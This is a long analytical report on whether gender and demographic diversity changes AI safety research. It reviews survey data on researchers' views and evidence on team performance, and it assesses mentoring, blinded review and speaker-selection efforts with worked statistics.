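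Something other than money could explain the result. If women avoid places with a bad reputation, as some accounts from the Bay Area suggest, mixed teams will tend to be the well-run ones. Yang and colleagues also found that mixed teams were rarer than they would be if people chose co-authors without regard to gender, so the people who form them may be unusual, perhaps in being more open to new collaborators in general.

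Yang and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by comparing papers the same researchers wrote in different teams and adjusting for the researchers' positions in professional networks. Mixed teams' advantage remained, so it is unlikely that they do better only because they contain better scientists. The comparison can't rule out differences between one researcher's projects. For example, a scientist who wins a large grant may both recruit more widely and do more ambitious work. The result also comes from medicine, where half of all patients are women, and may not apply to work such as interpretability.

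Even if people from under-represented groups have more original ideas, their field may not use them. Hofstra and colleagues (2020), in *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, studied the theses of about 1.2 million people who earned American doctorates between 1977 and 2015. They counted a thesis as novel when it linked two concepts that no earlier thesis had linked. Students whose gender or race was under-represented in their discipline made more of these new links. But their links were taken up less often by later students, and their novel work was less likely than other students' to lead to an academic career.

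The two effects can offset each other. If one group proposes 10% more new ideas than another, but others take up its ideas at a 15% lower rate, the field uses 6.5% fewer new ideas from the first group than from the second (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935). Recruiting more people from the first group would add original ideas, but much of the benefit would depend on whether other researchers used them.

Another, less worrying explanation for low uptake is that later students may have ignored some links because most new combinations of concepts are not useful. Hofstra and colleagues counted new links and tracked their use, but they could not measure how good each idea was. Their study also compares individuals, so it provides no direct evidence about mixed teams. Someone who studies an unusual subject will probably link unusual concepts, which makes it hard to separate originality from the choice of topic.

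As a measure of quality, citations have the same weakness. Studies that count them will understate what women contribute if readers undervalue work by women, and overstate it if mixed teams are cited more because they know more people.

### How to test safety research

Woolley's groups solved puzzles and Yang's teams wrote medical papers, so neither study tested whether mixed teams find more flaws in a safety plan or more hidden faults in an AI system. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Organisers would plant a known number of flaws in a set of safety plans, or train AI models with hidden bad behaviour, and ask teams of three to find as many as possible in an afternoon. They would assign people to teams at random while keeping the teams matched on test scores, experience and field of study. Graders would not know who was on each team when they counted the flaws it had found.

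Including some all-male teams with mixed disciplines would test the sceptics' proposal to look for varied training instead of gender diversity. All-female teams would show whether any benefit came from mixing men and women or from having more women. Recording the conversations would show whether teams acted on the flaws that women pointed out, since Hofstra and colleagues' results suggest they might not.

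The main obstacle is the number of people required. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between mixed and all-male teams. An experiment would need roughly 390 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. With three people per team, that is about 2,340 people, twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025.

Fellowship applicants would be a more realistic source of volunteers. MATS's figures for its summer 2026 round include 918 men and 430 women. If all the men and enough of the women took part, organisers could form about 180 teams of three men and 180 teams of two men and one woman. That would be enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. Giving each team several tasks, or reshuffling people into new teams between tasks, would make the scores less noisy and smaller gaps detectable.

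An afternoon's exercise would test only how well teams catch planted errors. To study longer projects, a fellowship could randomly assign its fellows to groups whose members comment on each other's drafts, then ask outside reviewers to judge the finished papers without knowing who wrote them. A round of about 125 fellows, in groups of five, would produce only about 25 groups, so getting an answer would take many years.

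## Whether different people would choose different research

Even if mixed teams solve problems no better than all-male ones, they might choose different problems. That would change the direction of research but not necessarily improve it. A careful study can still answer an unimportant question, and a newcomer's unusual priorities may be worse than those of the people already in the field.

### Women's views on alignment

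In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics. AE Studio called these differences meaningful and suggested recruiting more well-qualified women.

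The sample included only about a dozen women, so even a large difference could be due to chance. If a share *p* of *n* people agree with a statement, a standard 95% interval for the true share (the Wilson interval, which suits small samples) is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

| Group | Number who agree | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
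| 12 women | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |
| 12 women | 6 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 12 women | 9 | 75% | 47–91% |
| 105 men | 53 | 50% | 41–60% |

If half of the men and three-quarters of the women agreed with a statement, the women's interval would still include 50%.

Men and women can also be compared by their average scores on the survey's five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of one point, the averages for 12 women and 105 men would have to differ by about 0.6 points, a sizable difference, to pass the usual test of statistical significance. AE Studio also asked about many topics. If men and women thought alike on 20 unrelated questions, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one difference passed the test.

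AE Studio published the anonymised answers and its code in *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can check how large the differences are, though reanalysis can't make up for the small number of women.

Many men share at least one of the views that AE Studio associates with women. More than 55% of all the alignment researchers surveyed, or about 69 people, agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary. Only a dozen of the researchers were women, so at least 57 of those who agreed were not. Respondents suggested bringing in psychologists, neuroscientists, game theorists, lawyers and philosophers. The researchers underestimated how much their colleagues supported the idea, which may be part of the obstacle to it.

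### What MATS applicants want to study

MATS has data on many more women. Its staff compared the research interests of 719 men and women who applied for the summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Men's interest most exceeded women's in interpretability, and women's most exceeded men's in AI governance. Women were also more interested than men in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people. MATS staff thought this fitted AE Studio's finding about coexistence.

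If about a quarter of the 719 applicants were women, and 30% of applicants chose a given subject, the margin of error for the difference between men and women would be about eight percentage points. The largest gaps are therefore much less likely to be due to chance than any in AE Studio's survey. But the two surveys match less closely than they seem to, because someone can study bargaining between AI agents and still think that humans must keep AI under strict control.

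MATS staff suggested that academic background might explain the pattern. They estimated that men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. In a hypothetical applicant pool, half of those with technical degrees and a tenth of the rest want to work on interpretability, regardless of gender. If 90% of the men and 70% of the women have technical degrees, 46% of the men and 38% of the women will choose interpretability, and the eight-point gap will be due entirely to the difference in degrees.

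Comparing men and women who studied the same subject would test this explanation, but MATS does not appear to have published such a comparison. The comparison could still mislead, because the same interests can shape both a person's degree and their choice of research. For example, a woman who cares about institutions may study politics and later apply for governance work. Adjusting for degree subject would then hide part of the difference the test was meant to find.

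If academic background accounts for the gap, an organisation that wants to change what it studies will not do so by replacing a male physicist with a female physicist, but it might by hiring a political scientist of either sex.

### Priorities within effective altruism

The EA Survey is large enough to separate gender from several other traits. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) used about 1,850 responses to examine how people rated different causes, adjusting for age, ethnicity, student status, the year they joined the movement and how engaged they were with it.

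Women and non-binary people gave higher priority than men to climate change and mental health. Ballan's summary of the same research, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, adds global poverty. Neither write-up lists AI risk among the causes on which men and women clearly differed. When respondents divided the movement's resources between broad areas, men gave slightly more to longtermist causes, but the link was marginal.

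Engagement mattered far more than gender in how respondents divided resources. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. The highly engaged gave 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term, while the less engaged gave 45.8%.

The gender difference could hardly change the movement's overall priorities. If men would give longtermist causes three percentage points more than women would, raising women's share of the movement from 26% to 50% would reduce the average allocation by about 0.7 points. The gap between more and less engaged members is 13 times as large.

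However, gender may have its effect partly through engagement. If women who care most about climate change find little to do in effective altruism, they will become less engaged or leave. Adjusting for engagement will then make a difference that began with gender look like an effect of engagement, and the sample will not include the women who left.

The previous edition of the *EA Survey* found stronger links between demographics and cause preferences. Men, white people and younger people were more likely to favour longtermist causes over near-term ones, even after adjusting for other traits. The surveys measured these preferences differently, so the difference in results doesn't show that the gap between groups has closed.

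Pedersen and Moss also tested whether living in the United States affected people's priorities, then dropped country from the main analysis. The apparent effect came mostly from a few countries, such as India and the Philippines, whose residents gave unusual answers. Americans answered much like people in most other countries. Comparing Americans with everyone else is therefore a poor way to predict what a more international movement would want, because that would depend on which countries the newcomers came from.

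### Differences among AI experts and between countries

Women in AI are less optimistic than men about the technology. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 63% of the men and 36% of the women among American AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among the general public, 17% expected this, and men were again more positive than women, but by a smaller margin.

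Men and women with expertise in AI evidently still think differently about it. But a woman who doubts that AI will benefit the country may expect it to increase unemployment or discrimination rather than cause extinction, in which case she might want AI safety researchers to work on something else. Men and women in AI also specialise in different subjects, so academic background could explain part of the gap in their views.

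Differences between countries can be even larger. In another Pew survey from 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

Researchers' forecasts about AI also differ by where they studied. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with undergraduate degrees from North America.

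*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* examines the group's 2022 survey. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in North America were more likely than those from Europe or Asia to see at least a 5% chance that such machines would be extremely bad for humanity. Researchers with five years' experience or less were more worried than senior ones, and those who had thought most about the subject were more worried than those who had thought little.

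The analysis covered one trait at a time, so it can't separate these influences. North American researchers may have heard more about AI risk. Vael Gates separately interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. European and American students who read the same arguments might reach the same conclusion.

If national differences persist after people join the field, recruiting more researchers from Europe and Asia could make it less focused on extinction. Some supporters of diversity would welcome that, while others want a more international field because they think extinction is a serious risk, and would hope for a different result.

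### Insiders and the public

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Of these, 64% said they feared that AI would cause job losses, and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking. Job loss was the most common fear in every state, so recruiting from more parts of the country would not by itself bring in people with a different main concern.

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries. Hope and alarm usually existed within the same person rather than dividing people into camps. One Israeli lawyer, for example, used AI to review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read without it. The respondents already used Claude and agreed to an interview, so they may be more hopeful than the public.

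Occupation can matter much more than gender or home state. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees many of the same questions in August 2026.

| Expectation or experience | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
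| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | More than half |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

The two groups' different gender mix can't explain a gap this large. Even if men in the general public were ten percentage points more likely than women to expect a Nobel-level discovery, only about 44% of an all-male sample of the public would expect one, less than half the figure for Anthropic's staff. Education, age and income might explain more, since the headline comparison does not match the two groups on them.

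The survey's format also exaggerates the gap somewhat. The public could answer "don't know", while Anthropic's staff could only skip a question. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and that the analysis left them out. If 20% chose it for the question about Nobel-level discoveries, only 31% of all the adults surveyed expected one by 2030.

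The two groups reason about jobs in much the same way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of what AI can do. Employees who use the newest models every day may know something that the public doesn't. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to apply to an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. One survey can't show which of these explanations matters most.

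For AI safety, the comparison suggests that a recruit's next employer could affect her expectations more than her background did. A woman who joins an AI company may soon agree more with her male colleagues than with women elsewhere about how fast AI will improve. The comparison is weaker evidence about her values, because Sacher and colleagues asked mostly for predictions.

### What happened in medicine

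The best evidence that researchers' gender affects what they study comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted across decades and research areas.

The researchers used software from the National Library of Medicine to classify 441,504 patents by their titles, abstracts and opening text. Mostly male teams were more likely to work on problems such as erectile dysfunction, and mostly female teams on menopause or breast cancer. Women also noticed different needs within the same disease. According to *Too few women get to invent*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, women who worked on conditions such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, were still more likely to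 aim their inventions at female patients.

The effect on the whole field is smaller than the 35% increase suggests. The researchers estimated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%. That implies a starting total of about 54,000 such inventions. Their share of all inventions would have risen from 12% to roughly 14%. Thousands of extra inventions could help many patients, but they would have changed the overall direction of biomedical research only a little.

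Medical papers show a similar pattern. In 2017, Mathias Nielsen and colleagues examined more than 1.5 million of them and found that papers with more women among their authors were more likely to analyse sex or gender. They adjusted for country, disease and area of research. In their own analysis of papers, Koning and colleagues found that women's discoveries were 12% more likely than men's to benefit women, a much smaller difference than in patents.

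These studies can't prove that gender itself changed people's choices. Employers may steer women towards women's health, or investors may trust women more on that subject. Still, male and female inventors in biomedicine have different interests despite broadly similar training.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

In medicine, personal experience can suggest a research question. Linda Griffith, a bioengineer at MIT who studies endometriosis, has the condition herself. Patricia Bath invented a laser treatment for cataracts after noticing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be blind. Whether personal experience also suggests research questions in AI safety depends on the kind of work.

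A critic of the Athena mentorship programme pointed out that interpretability is the field where it is hardest to argue that different people would choose different research. Much of the work is building general tools, and there is little reason to expect women to build different ones. Researchers do still have to choose which behaviour to explain, and someone who has experienced discrimination might study how a model represents race before studying how it does arithmetic.

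Evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, are closer to medicine. An evaluator has to imagine how a model might hurt someone before she can test for it. A woman who has been stalked may think to test whether a model will help a user find a former partner's address. Language may matter even more than gender. A Yoruba speaker can check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Yoruba. A team of English speakers might neglect this check or do it badly.

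Evaluators looking for severe dangers mostly test whether a model can help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. An engineered virus would threaten everyone, so a tester's gender gives her little special insight into it, and her knowledge of virology would be much more useful.

Governance leaves the most room for differences in priorities, because its researchers choose which risks governments should deal with and who should bear the burden. It is also the subject in which women's interest most exceeds men's among MATS applicants. If women bring different priorities to the field, they may therefore have the most influence in governance, where they are probably least scarce. Adding women to governance teams would do little to broaden the range of questions that interpretability researchers choose to study.

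### Whether selection and training make people alike

A field might recruit from many groups and still end up with people who agree with each other. Suppose concern about AI risk follows a bell curve in two groups, and the average in one is 0.3 standard deviations higher than in the other. If only people at least 1.5 standard deviations above the less worried group's average join the field, the more worried group will supply more members, but the average gap in concern between members from the two groups will shrink to about 0.05 standard deviations.

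This happens only for the trait the field selects on and for traits closely linked to it. Everyone in the example is very worried about AI, but they may still disagree about whether to control it or coexist with it. Selection for mathematical ability could likewise leave political differences unchanged.

MATS selects for skills as well as for agreement with the field's ranking of AI risks. According to MATS, mentors in interpretability give heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while those in AI control and oversight value software engineering and soft skills. A woman who gets into an interpretability group therefore probably has much the same training as the men. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* describes a single overall score for applicants in all areas of empirical research and raises the question of whether separate scores would serve mentors better. Separate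 scores might match people to projects more accurately, but they could also make each group more uniform.

AE Studio found signs that alignment researchers still differ in their values after selection into the field. A statistical model that used their personality traits and moral values predicted their opinions about the field better than chance. Of these traits, how much they valued liberty best predicted whether they supported a pause in AI development. An organisation that wants a range of views on a pause could therefore ask applicants how much they value liberty, or ask them directly about a pause.

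Evidence from medicine and Pew's survey suggests that training does not erase every difference between men and women. The EA Survey suggests that the remaining differences are small among people who join the movement, at least in their views on which causes matter most. MATS could test which pattern applies to AI safety by comparing the projects chosen by male and female fellows with similar degrees, but its recent rounds included so few women that only a large gap would be distinguishable from chance.

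Junior researchers may also have little freedom to act on their preferences. At MATS they apply to work with particular mentors, whose interests limit the projects on offer. If a new round had twice as many women but the same mentors, most of its research could stay the same. Funders have even more influence. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey overestimated how promising other members considered AI risk, and AE Studio noted that the movement's spending matched these guesses better than its members' real opinions. A more varied membership can hold different priorities for years without changing the research if the same people choose and fund the projects.

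## What attempts to change the mix have achieved

Most attempts to bring more women into AI safety have been small mentoring programmes. Participants liked them, but none appears to have compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. The best evidence that mentoring can work comes from a randomised trial among economists. There are also some non-experimental data on blinded selection and on how conferences choose speakers.

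### Mentoring in AI safety and effective altruism

Athena, the mentorship programme whose rationale caused much argument in 2023, ran its first round in early 2024. Its founder, Claire Short, recruited 12 mentors and 13 fellows, plus two people who came only for the programme's week in Oxford. The fellows met their mentors for an hour a week for two months. Short wanted the fellows to finish with a research project, contacts and help finding a placement.

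In an appeal to fund a second round of Athena, Short reported positive feedback and said some participants had gone on to MATS and similar programmes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, asked whether they might have got in without Athena. Short had not asked participants that directly. The nearest survey question was whether Athena "will offer" advantages they couldn't find elsewhere, and ten of the 12 who answered said yes. The future tense suggests they answered before the programme ended, so the answers may reflect their hopes.

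Even a perfect follow-up of the 13 fellows would provide little evidence of whether Athena helped. If Short had chosen them by lottery from 26 good applicants, and half of those not chosen had found work in AI safety within two years, nearly all of the fellows would have to do the same before anyone could be confident that the program had made a difference.

The programme was cheap, receiving $20,000 through Manifund, or about $1,500 per fellow. A grant from the funder Lightspeed covered part of what Short had asked for. The 12 mentors spent roughly 115 hours in total on weekly meetings with the 13 fellows, equal to about three weeks of full-time work for one person.

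Athena later lengthened the programme to ten weeks. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* invited applications until August 2025. A 2024 mentor, quoted in Athena's *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women*, thought the programme brought in competent researchers who might otherwise have stayed out. The mentor's opinion is informed, but programmes choose which testimonials to publish. Athena does not appear to have published results for its later rounds or announced a 2026 round.

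In June 2023, Epoch AI (2023), a research group that studies trends in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute announced a summer programme for women, non-binary people and trans people. Participants worked in pairs on original research about the future of AI, for at least ten hours a week over nine weeks, under one of six mentors. Epoch required no experience and offered $1,000 to participants who asked for it. The two organisations don't seem to have published how many people took part or what they did next. A list of finished papers would have been an easy first measure of the programme's results.

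Magnify Mentoring, founded in 2019 as WANBAM, is much larger and covers all of effective altruism. Its founders were responding to the 2019 EA Survey. Personal contact was the most important reason respondents gave for staying involved, and women were twice as likely as men to mention a lack of diversity or welcome as a barrier. Volunteer mentors meet their mentees about once a month for six months. WANBAM reported that it had matched more than 300 people in two years on $182,000 of funding, or about $600 per person.

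Mentees in the third round gave the programme an average of 9.3 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Some reported promotions, grants and an internship. Some pairs stopped meeting after a few sessions because they didn't know what to discuss, so the organisers wrote a guide with topics for six meetings.

Magnify had 203 mentees in 2024–25, and those who answered a survey reported 24 changes of career plan (KMF, 2025, *Magnify Mentoring*). If each change came from a different person and nobody else changed plans, that is 12% of mentees. But people often seek a mentor because they are already thinking of changing careers, so some of these changes would probably have happened without one.

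### A randomised trial among economists

A lottery for places can answer Nanda's question, because the applicants who lose show what would have happened without the programme. In 2004 the American Economic Association's committee on women in the profession began the CeMENT workshops for junior women in economics departments where promotion depends heavily on research. More women applied than the workshops could take, so the organisers grouped suitable applicants by research area and drew names at random within each group. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) followed 365 women from the six rounds between 2004 and 2014.

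Each workshop lasted two days. Groups of four or five junior women and one or two senior women from the same research area spent about an hour on each participant's draft paper or grant proposal. Panels of mentors also gave advice on publishing, tenure and work-life balance. Many groups stayed in touch for years. *Mentoring Female Assistant Professors Enhances Their Success*, an article in Communications of the ACM by an economist who had been a mentor, describes monthly emails in which members reported their progress and set goals for the next month. Members of the most active groups also read each other's tenure statements and invited each other to give seminars.

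Of the 163 women who lost the lottery, 28 applied again and attended a later workshop, which complicates the comparison. Dropping them would spoil the randomisation, so Ginther and colleagues compared the women by the original draw and adjusted for the overlap. If every winner attended and 17% of the losers eventually did too, winning raised the chance of attending by 83 percentage points. A gap of 7.7 points between winners and losers would then mean that attending had an effect of 7.7 / 0.83 = 9.3 points.

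The table gives the estimated effects as of autumn 2018, four to 14 years after the workshops.

| Outcome | Share of all 365 women | Effect of attending, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job anywhere | 74% | +11 | 0 to 22 |
| Tenured or tenure-track job in a top-100 department | 28% | +16 | 5 to 27 |
| Tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 | −17 to 6 |
| Tenure in a top-50 department | 13% | +9 | 1 to 17 |
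| Tenure in an unranked department | 19% | −12 | −22 to −2 |
| Last known job outside academia | 23% | −10 | −20 to 1 |

The workshops seem to have kept women in academia and moved them towards better departments, but there is no sign that they increased the number with tenure. The share of women on the tenure track but not yet tenured was about 16 percentage points higher among those who attended (from the first and third rows), and some of them may have got tenure since 2018.

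These are large effects for two days' work, and the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be much smaller. Ginther and colleagues also tested nine career outcomes and registered the trial only after it had begun, which makes it more likely that an impressive result arose by chance. Even so, several of the effects are in the same direction, and there is a plausible mechanism. Women who attended published about 1.6 more papers before tenure, a sizeable difference given that the average for the whole sample was 7.3. *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) found that they also had three more co-authors. Among women with equal numbers of papers and grants, the effect on tenure in a top-50 department was about a third smaller, so contacts and advice may also have helped in ways that papers and grants don't capture.

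An article in Communications of the ACM argues that CeMENT's results probably apply to academic computer science, where women's share also fell with rank, from 25% of new doctorates to 14% of full professors. It is less clear whether they apply to AI safety. CeMENT helped women who already had good academic jobs, whereas many of Athena's applicants are trying to enter the field. AI safety also has no tenure system, and much of its work takes place in companies and non-profits. The trial is more relevant to mid-career researchers, and the field most lacks senior people.

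The trial also included no men, so it can't show that women gain more from mentoring than men do, or that the mentors have to be women. Good departments have a limited number of posts, so some of the women who attended may have got jobs that would otherwise have gone to women who lost the lottery. If so, the table overstates how much the workshops helped women as a group.

A programme as effective as CeMENT would still change a field's gender ratio slowly. Suppose a field has 540 men and 60 women, and a programme mentors 13 women a year, raising the share who stay by 11 percentage points. This would keep 1.4 more women in the field each year, or seven after five years, and raise women's share from 10% to 11%.

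Several professional associations, including the American Philosophical Association, have copied CeMENT, but they admit every eligible applicant, so they have no control group. An AI safety programme with more good applicants than places could create one by assigning places by lottery. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 50% to 61%, it would need about 320 people in each group. Reaching that number would take Athena 25 rounds, but a programme the size of MATS only three.

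### Blinded review at MATS

Until 2026, MATS's mentors each reviewed applications to their own research groups. For the summer 2026 round, MATS introduced a central, partly blinded review. Blinding hides details such as names from reviewers, who can't favour men if they don't know which applicants are men. Central review adds common criteria, which leave less room for individual mentors' tastes.

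MATS found no dramatic shift in outcomes by gender. Women passed slightly more often than men over the previous three rounds combined, but slightly less often in 2026. The gap moved 1.6 percentage points in men's favour, with a margin of error of four points. The reform could therefore have hurt women's chances or helped them a little.

Blinding could not have done much, because men and women already passed at similar rates. Suppose 918 men and 430 women apply, as in summer 2026, and 8% of the men pass. If bias cuts women's pass rate by a tenth, to 7.2%, women will be 30% of those who pass. Removing the bias would raise their share to 32%, or about three more women. Doubling the number of women who apply, while leaving the bias in place, would raise their share to about 46%.

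If the similar rates hide bias against stronger female applicants, blinding would help women more than this. But it can also hurt them. A critic commenting on Athena's announcement cited a study of French exams by Breda and Hillion (2016), in which women in male-dominated subjects such as physics and philosophy got better marks when examiners knew their gender. If MATS's mentors favoured women in the same way, a blinded review would admit fewer of them.

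MATS changed several things at once, including the use of a language model to score applications, so it can't isolate the effect of blinding. Partial blinding may also fail to hide an applicant's identity, since a mentor in a small field can recognise someone from a description of their last project. MATS expects a cleaner comparison after two more rounds under the central process.

### Speakers and organisers

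Conference organisers can change a lineup much faster than employers can change their staff. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Jo Handelsman compared speakers at 460 scientific symposia. Women were on average 25% of the speakers when all the organisers were men and 43% when at least one was a woman, according to HealthDay's *Female Conveners Up Number of Women at Scientific Symposia* (2014).

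The study found a correlation between having a woman on the organising team and having more women speakers, but it doesn't show that adding a woman to the team causes the increase. Women may organise more symposia in subjects where there are more women to invite. Suppose half of all symposia are in a subject that is 45% women, where 80% of organising teams include a woman. The other half are in a subject that is 20% women, where 30% of teams do. Even if every team ignores gender when choosing speakers, women will be 38% of the speakers for teams that include a woman and 26% for all-male teams.

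Later studies make it less likely that this explanation accounts for the whole link. *Proportion of Female Speakers at Academic Medical Conferences Across Multiple Specialties* covers 98 conferences and finds the same link after adjusting for women's share of each specialty and region. But societies that care about the issue may both appoint women as organisers and invite women to speak.

Explicit policies may also matter. Débarre, Rode and Ugelvig (2018), in *Gender equity at scientific events*, estimated that women made up 32% of the evolutionary biologists organisers might invite. Organisers who said they had considered gender invited more women than those who had not. At two series of congresses between 2001 and 2017, the share of women was higher when the call for symposia included equal-opportunity guidelines. But guidelines became more common as attitudes changed, so they may account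 for only part of the difference.

Women gave 25.9% of the talks at the American Society for Microbiology's annual meeting in 2012 and 48.5% in 2015, and the share of all-male panels fell from 31.4% to 4.1%, according to Inside Higher Ed (2015). Casadevall attributes the change to the society showing its programme committee the figures, putting more women on organising teams and telling organisers to try to avoid all-male sessions. There was no control group, but the pool of microbiologists can't have changed enough in three years to explain the increase.

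The yearly figures fit this account. In 2014 women gave 44.4% of the talks, yet 29.6% of panels were all male. If organisers had assigned women at random to panels of four, about 10% of panels would have been all male. Almost all of the fall in all-male panels came the following year, when women's share of talks rose by only four points. Organisers had probably begun to pay attention to the gender balance of each panel.

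Equal numbers of male and female speakers would be harder to reach in AI safety than in microbiology. In a field with 540 men and 60 women, an organiser who wanted ten speakers of each sex would have to invite women at nine times the rate of men. If every conference did this, the same few women would spend much of their time giving talks. Débarre and colleagues mention frequent invitations as one reason women may turn down more of them. A target close to women's share of the field would avoid this problem, but it would do less to make women visible.

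All of these studies count who is on stage. Workshop participants in Rotterdam favored inviting more women to speak so that women in the audience would later join the field, but the studies don't show whether this happens.

### Race and country

There is less evidence about programmes for underrepresented racial and national groups. The American Economic Association also runs a mentoring programme for doctoral students and new PhDs from racial and ethnic minorities. *The Long-Run Impacts of Mentoring Underrepresented Minority Groups in Economics* (2025) compares its mentees with similar people who finished their doctorates in the same year. Mentees were more likely to have a tenured or tenure-track job, but many other outcomes did not differ between the two groups. The programme did not assign places by lottery, so those who signed up may already have been keener on academic careers.

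In July 2025 Magnify Mentoring opened a round to people of all genders from groups that are rare in effective altruism, especially those from poorer countries, low-income households and under-represented ethnic groups. Magnify's 203 mentees in 2024–25 lived in 51 countries, while most respondents to surveys of effective altruism live in North America and Europe. KMF does not say how many of the mentees work on AI safety.

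Remote programmes avoid visas and travel costs, but time zones still exclude some people. Epoch's programme was open to people anywhere, with meetings between 16:00 and 19:00 British time. That was early afternoon in São Paulo and evening in Nairobi, but in Singapore the meetings would have started at 23:00 or later.

The alternative is to train people near where they live, as the ILINA Program in Nairobi does for African researchers. This helps those who can't get a visa or leave their families. However, graduates then need a local employer, a remote job or a visa to work abroad, so the number of people trained is a poor measure of success. It would be better to count how many still work on AI safety two years later, and how many of them had to emigrate.

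### Objections to targeted programmes

Some people think it unfair to exclude men, and one reader of Epoch's announcement called "everyone but cis men" a "pretty vile policy". A man from an obscure university with no contacts in the field has much the same problem as a woman in that position, and a woman at a leading laboratory may need less help than either. Supporters can reply that men still get about seven in ten places at MATS, and that a women's programme adds places instead of taking them away. The second point holds only if the money and mentors would not otherwise have gone to a programme open to everyone. Magnify's 2025 round avoided the problem by including men from under-represented groups, but an open programme may not attract women who want to get away from a mostly male environment.

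A second worry is stigma, since colleagues may assume that graduates of a women-only programme could not have succeeded without it. CeMENT is some evidence against a severe effect, because the women who attended did better in the top departments, where a stigma should have hurt them most. But colleagues may not have known who attended, since a two-day workshop is easy to leave off a CV. Stigma seems more likely when organisers give someone a job or a speaking slot partly because of her gender, and least likely under blinded review, where reviewers do not know applicants' gender.

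Others object that the effort would be better spent on research. Short replied to critics of Athena that nobody has to choose between diversity and reducing existential risk, because the programme pursues both. Mentors spent about nine hours each, so the programme took little time directly from research. The larger drawback is that a mentor who takes on an Athena fellow may turn down someone else. If that person is an equally able man, the programme changes who enters the field but not how much talent it has.
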